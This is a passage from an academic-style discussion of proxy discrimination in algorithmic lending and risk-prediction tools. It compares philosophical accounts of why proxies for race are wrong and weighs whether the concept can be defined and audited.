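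Alexander and Cole's argument gives decision-makers a reason not to find out why their policies work. They discuss a school that does not know its admissions policy works because of a correlation with race. They say its ignorance "establishes innocence", but they are uncomfortable with rewarding ignorance. Once the school learns why the policy works, they see almost no moral difference between continuing it and having adopted it knowingly. A bank in the same position would therefore do better never to audit its model. Grimmelmann and Westreich objected to legal tests that depend on what an employer knows for this reason. An applicant whom the bank refuses is also no better off if the bank does not know why its model works.

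In *Learning to Discriminate*, Davies and Douglas (2020) compare three tools a court could use to predict whether an offender will commit another crime: one that includes race, a machine learning tool that has learned a perfect proxy for race, and a traditional tool with an imperfect proxy. They call a combination of features a perfect proxy if it captures the whole correlation between race and recorded reoffending, so that adding race would not change anyone's risk category. They then compare the tool that has learned the perfect proxy with the other two on several accounts of why discrimination is wrong.

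| Why discrimination is wrong | Perfect proxy compared with using race | Perfect proxy compared with an imperfect one |
|---|---|---|
| It penalises people for things they cannot control | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| It ignores differences between individuals | No clear difference | Probably less wrong, because the tool makes finer distinctions |
| It has bad effects that do not depend on what people believe | Equally wrong | Could be better or worse |
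| It humiliates people or makes them distrust the state | Could differ, if people see the two differently | Could be less wrong, if fewer people know about it |
| It expresses disrespect | Can be equally wrong, once people know about it | Can be more wrong, especially if the imperfect proxy is weak |

The clearest result is in the third row. A perfect proxy puts the same people in the same risk categories as race itself does, so every consequence that depends only on those categories is the same. If discrimination is wrong because of those consequences, excluding race while keeping the proxy does not make it less wrong.

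Replacing an imperfect proxy with a perfect one can reduce or increase the disparity. Davies and Douglas imagine a group that is poorer than average, which makes reoffending more likely, but also has stronger family ties, which make it less likely. A traditional tool that measures poverty but not family ties would overestimate the group's risk, and a perfect proxy would correct this. If the traditional tool instead missed forms of deprivation that are common in the group, a perfect proxy would raise the group's predicted risk.

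A hidden proxy may do less psychological harm than the open use of race, because people cannot feel humiliated by profiling they don't know about. But it may still be worse overall, because a democratic state arguably should not judge people in ways the public cannot examine.

To explain how a proxy can express disrespect, Davies and Douglas describe two neighbouring towns. Everyone in Springfield hates everyone in Shelbyville, but no one from either town has visited the other. The residents do not know that all Springfielders are white and all Shelbyvillians are Black, or that racism and poverty drove Black families out of Springfield generations ago. Then a man from Springfield finds out and tells the rest of the town, and they go on hating Shelbyvillians. Davies and Douglas think it is very doubtful that avoiding Shelbyville expressed racial disrespect before the discovery, but very plausible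 that it does afterwards. They would be less sure if Springfield were 55% white and Shelbyville 55% Black.

This helps with the proxies that caused trouble for Hellman's theory. An obscure combination of features may mean nothing at first but acquire a racial meaning once the public learns what it does, so an audit could change what it means to keep using a model.

However, the story uses a stronger proxy than their definition requires. In the first version, living in Shelbyville coincides exactly with being Black. Their definition requires only that adding race would not change the classifications, which can be true even of a proxy that often misidentifies people's race. In the version of the loan example with savings, residence and savings together are a perfect proxy because group membership adds nothing to the predictions, yet 28% of the people the bank refuses belong to group B. The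 argument about outcomes applies fully to this model, but it is less certain that the argument about disrespect does.

Because group membership adds nothing to the model's predictions, its features are a perfect proxy under Davies and Douglas's definition, but Prince and Schwarcz would say that the model uses no proxy. Davies and Douglas ask whether the model sorts people as race would, while Prince and Schwarcz ask whether race is what makes the features useful.

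Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, start from theories that locate racism in unequal structures of power rather than in individual intentions. They argue that we should ask whether using an algorithm perpetuates or reduces social stratification, not whether it achieves some kind of parity between groups. This test gives a plausible reason to object to the bank's model but not to a preference for first-generation students. It also makes the concept of a proxy nearly unnecessary, because an algorithm can worsen stratification whether or not it uses one.

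### Cluster concepts and essentially contested concepts

These disagreements about what is wrong with proxies fit Tschantz's view that "proxy discrimination" names a cluster of concerns. Philosophers call a concept a cluster concept if it has no strict definition but applies when enough features on a list are present. Wittgenstein's example was games. Many involve competition, rules or amusement, but no single feature seems to be shared by all games and only games. Tschantz's seven relations could form such a list, although he requires capacity and generally also use.

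Counting the relations does not work well, however. Five of the seven hold for the genetic test for sickle cell anaemia, all except capacity-induced use and substitution. Five also hold for the bank that hides its redlining by approving keen southerners and reluctant northerners, assuming it would have used race directly if it could. The two that do not hold for the bank are bottom-line impact and consequential use.

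A useful medical test and a deliberate scheme to sort people by race therefore get the same score. Tschantz's scale also accounts for how strong each relation is and how sensitive the attributes are, but it would still need weights, and the right weights depend on why we object to proxies. To that extent, Hellman is right that we cannot apply the concept without deciding why the attribute is protected.

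Tschantz also suggests that proxy discrimination may be an essentially contested concept, a category that the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in 1956 with examples including art and democracy. Gallie thought that such a concept expresses a value judgement and has several parts, which people reasonably weigh differently as circumstances change. Each side knows that others dispute its usage, but they are still arguing about the same concept because they all look back to a shared example. Gallie hoped that their competition would help to develop what was valuable in that example.

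Proxy discrimination fits this description fairly well, except that Gallie had valued achievements in mind and proxy discrimination is a wrong. The shared example could be a lender who picks postcodes to avoid Black customers. This would probably count as using a proxy for Prince and Schwarcz, Johnson and Hellman, and under the Supreme Court's test of intention. These accounts differ on which changes to the example matter, such as removing the intention or adding data on savings.

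But part of the dispute disappears once people use different words for the different senses of proxy discrimination. If one auditor reports that residence reveals group membership and another reports that no one chose it for that reason, both can be right. A disagreement that clearer terms can resolve is not essentially contested. Hellman's question is harder to resolve this way, because a court must decide whether to demand the heavier justification and can't give a different answer for each sense of the term.

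### Whether the lack of an agreed definition is a reason to stop defining

Even if Tschantz is right that proxy discrimination has no canonical definition, that alone is not a reason to stop trying to define and eliminate it. People often make exact rules for concepts that have no exact boundary. Many US states, for example, set the driving age at sixteen, though no particular birthday makes someone mature enough to drive. Such a rule misjudges some people on both sides of the cutoff, but it is still better than having each official decide who is mature enough.

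As with measures of capacity, a convention can settle where to put a cut-off but not which scale to use. The natural remedy for the larger problem of choosing a scale is to give each relation its own name. Sharma says the distributional proxy test finds features with "significant proxy capacity". *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* has separate tests for proxy capacity and proxy use, which together identify what it calls "inherent direct discrimination". Neither work needs to settle what proxy discrimination really is.

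Tschantz could accept most of this, since he objected partly to the name and allowed for suppressing well-chosen subsets of the most worrying cases. His reason was that these would also be particularly worrying cases of unequal impact. That is too narrow, because it leaves out the bank that hides its redlining by approving applicants at equal rates, 50% in each group. That bank is still worth catching because it deliberately refuses the keen applicants from the north, most of whom belong to group A.

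He is right to insist on the name, though, because a narrow test can make a model sound better than it is. Sharma mentions a US Federal Reserve definition under which a feature is a proxy only if all its predictive power comes from its association with a demographic group. In the loan example, the brand of soap would be a proxy but residence would not. A bank that used only residence could then say that its model contained no proxies while approving 20% of one group and 80% of the other. If the bank had to say instead that no feature gets all its predictive power from group membership, its claim would still be true but would be much less reassuring.

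### Deciding what to audit first

Tschantz would use the concept to help auditors set priorities. He suggests that they begin with the features that have the most capacity or the largest effect on the model, or with those for which other relations also hold. The importance of the decision matters too, so auditors would examine decisions about bail or loans before decisions about shoe advertisements.

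*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) suggests that policymakers may expect companies to identify and eliminate "strong" proxies. Strength is a matter of degree, but a company has to either keep a feature or drop it, so somebody must decide which measure of strength to use and where to draw the line.

Ranking a feature too high for review does less harm than wrongly banning it, because the ranking mistake only wastes some of an auditor's time, while a ban can deprive patients or borrowers of something they need. The sickle-cell test might come near the top of a list that ranks features by how much they contribute to racial differences in a hospital's predictions. An auditor who looked into it would find that the test predicts the disease just as well among people of the same race, and could move on to the next feature.
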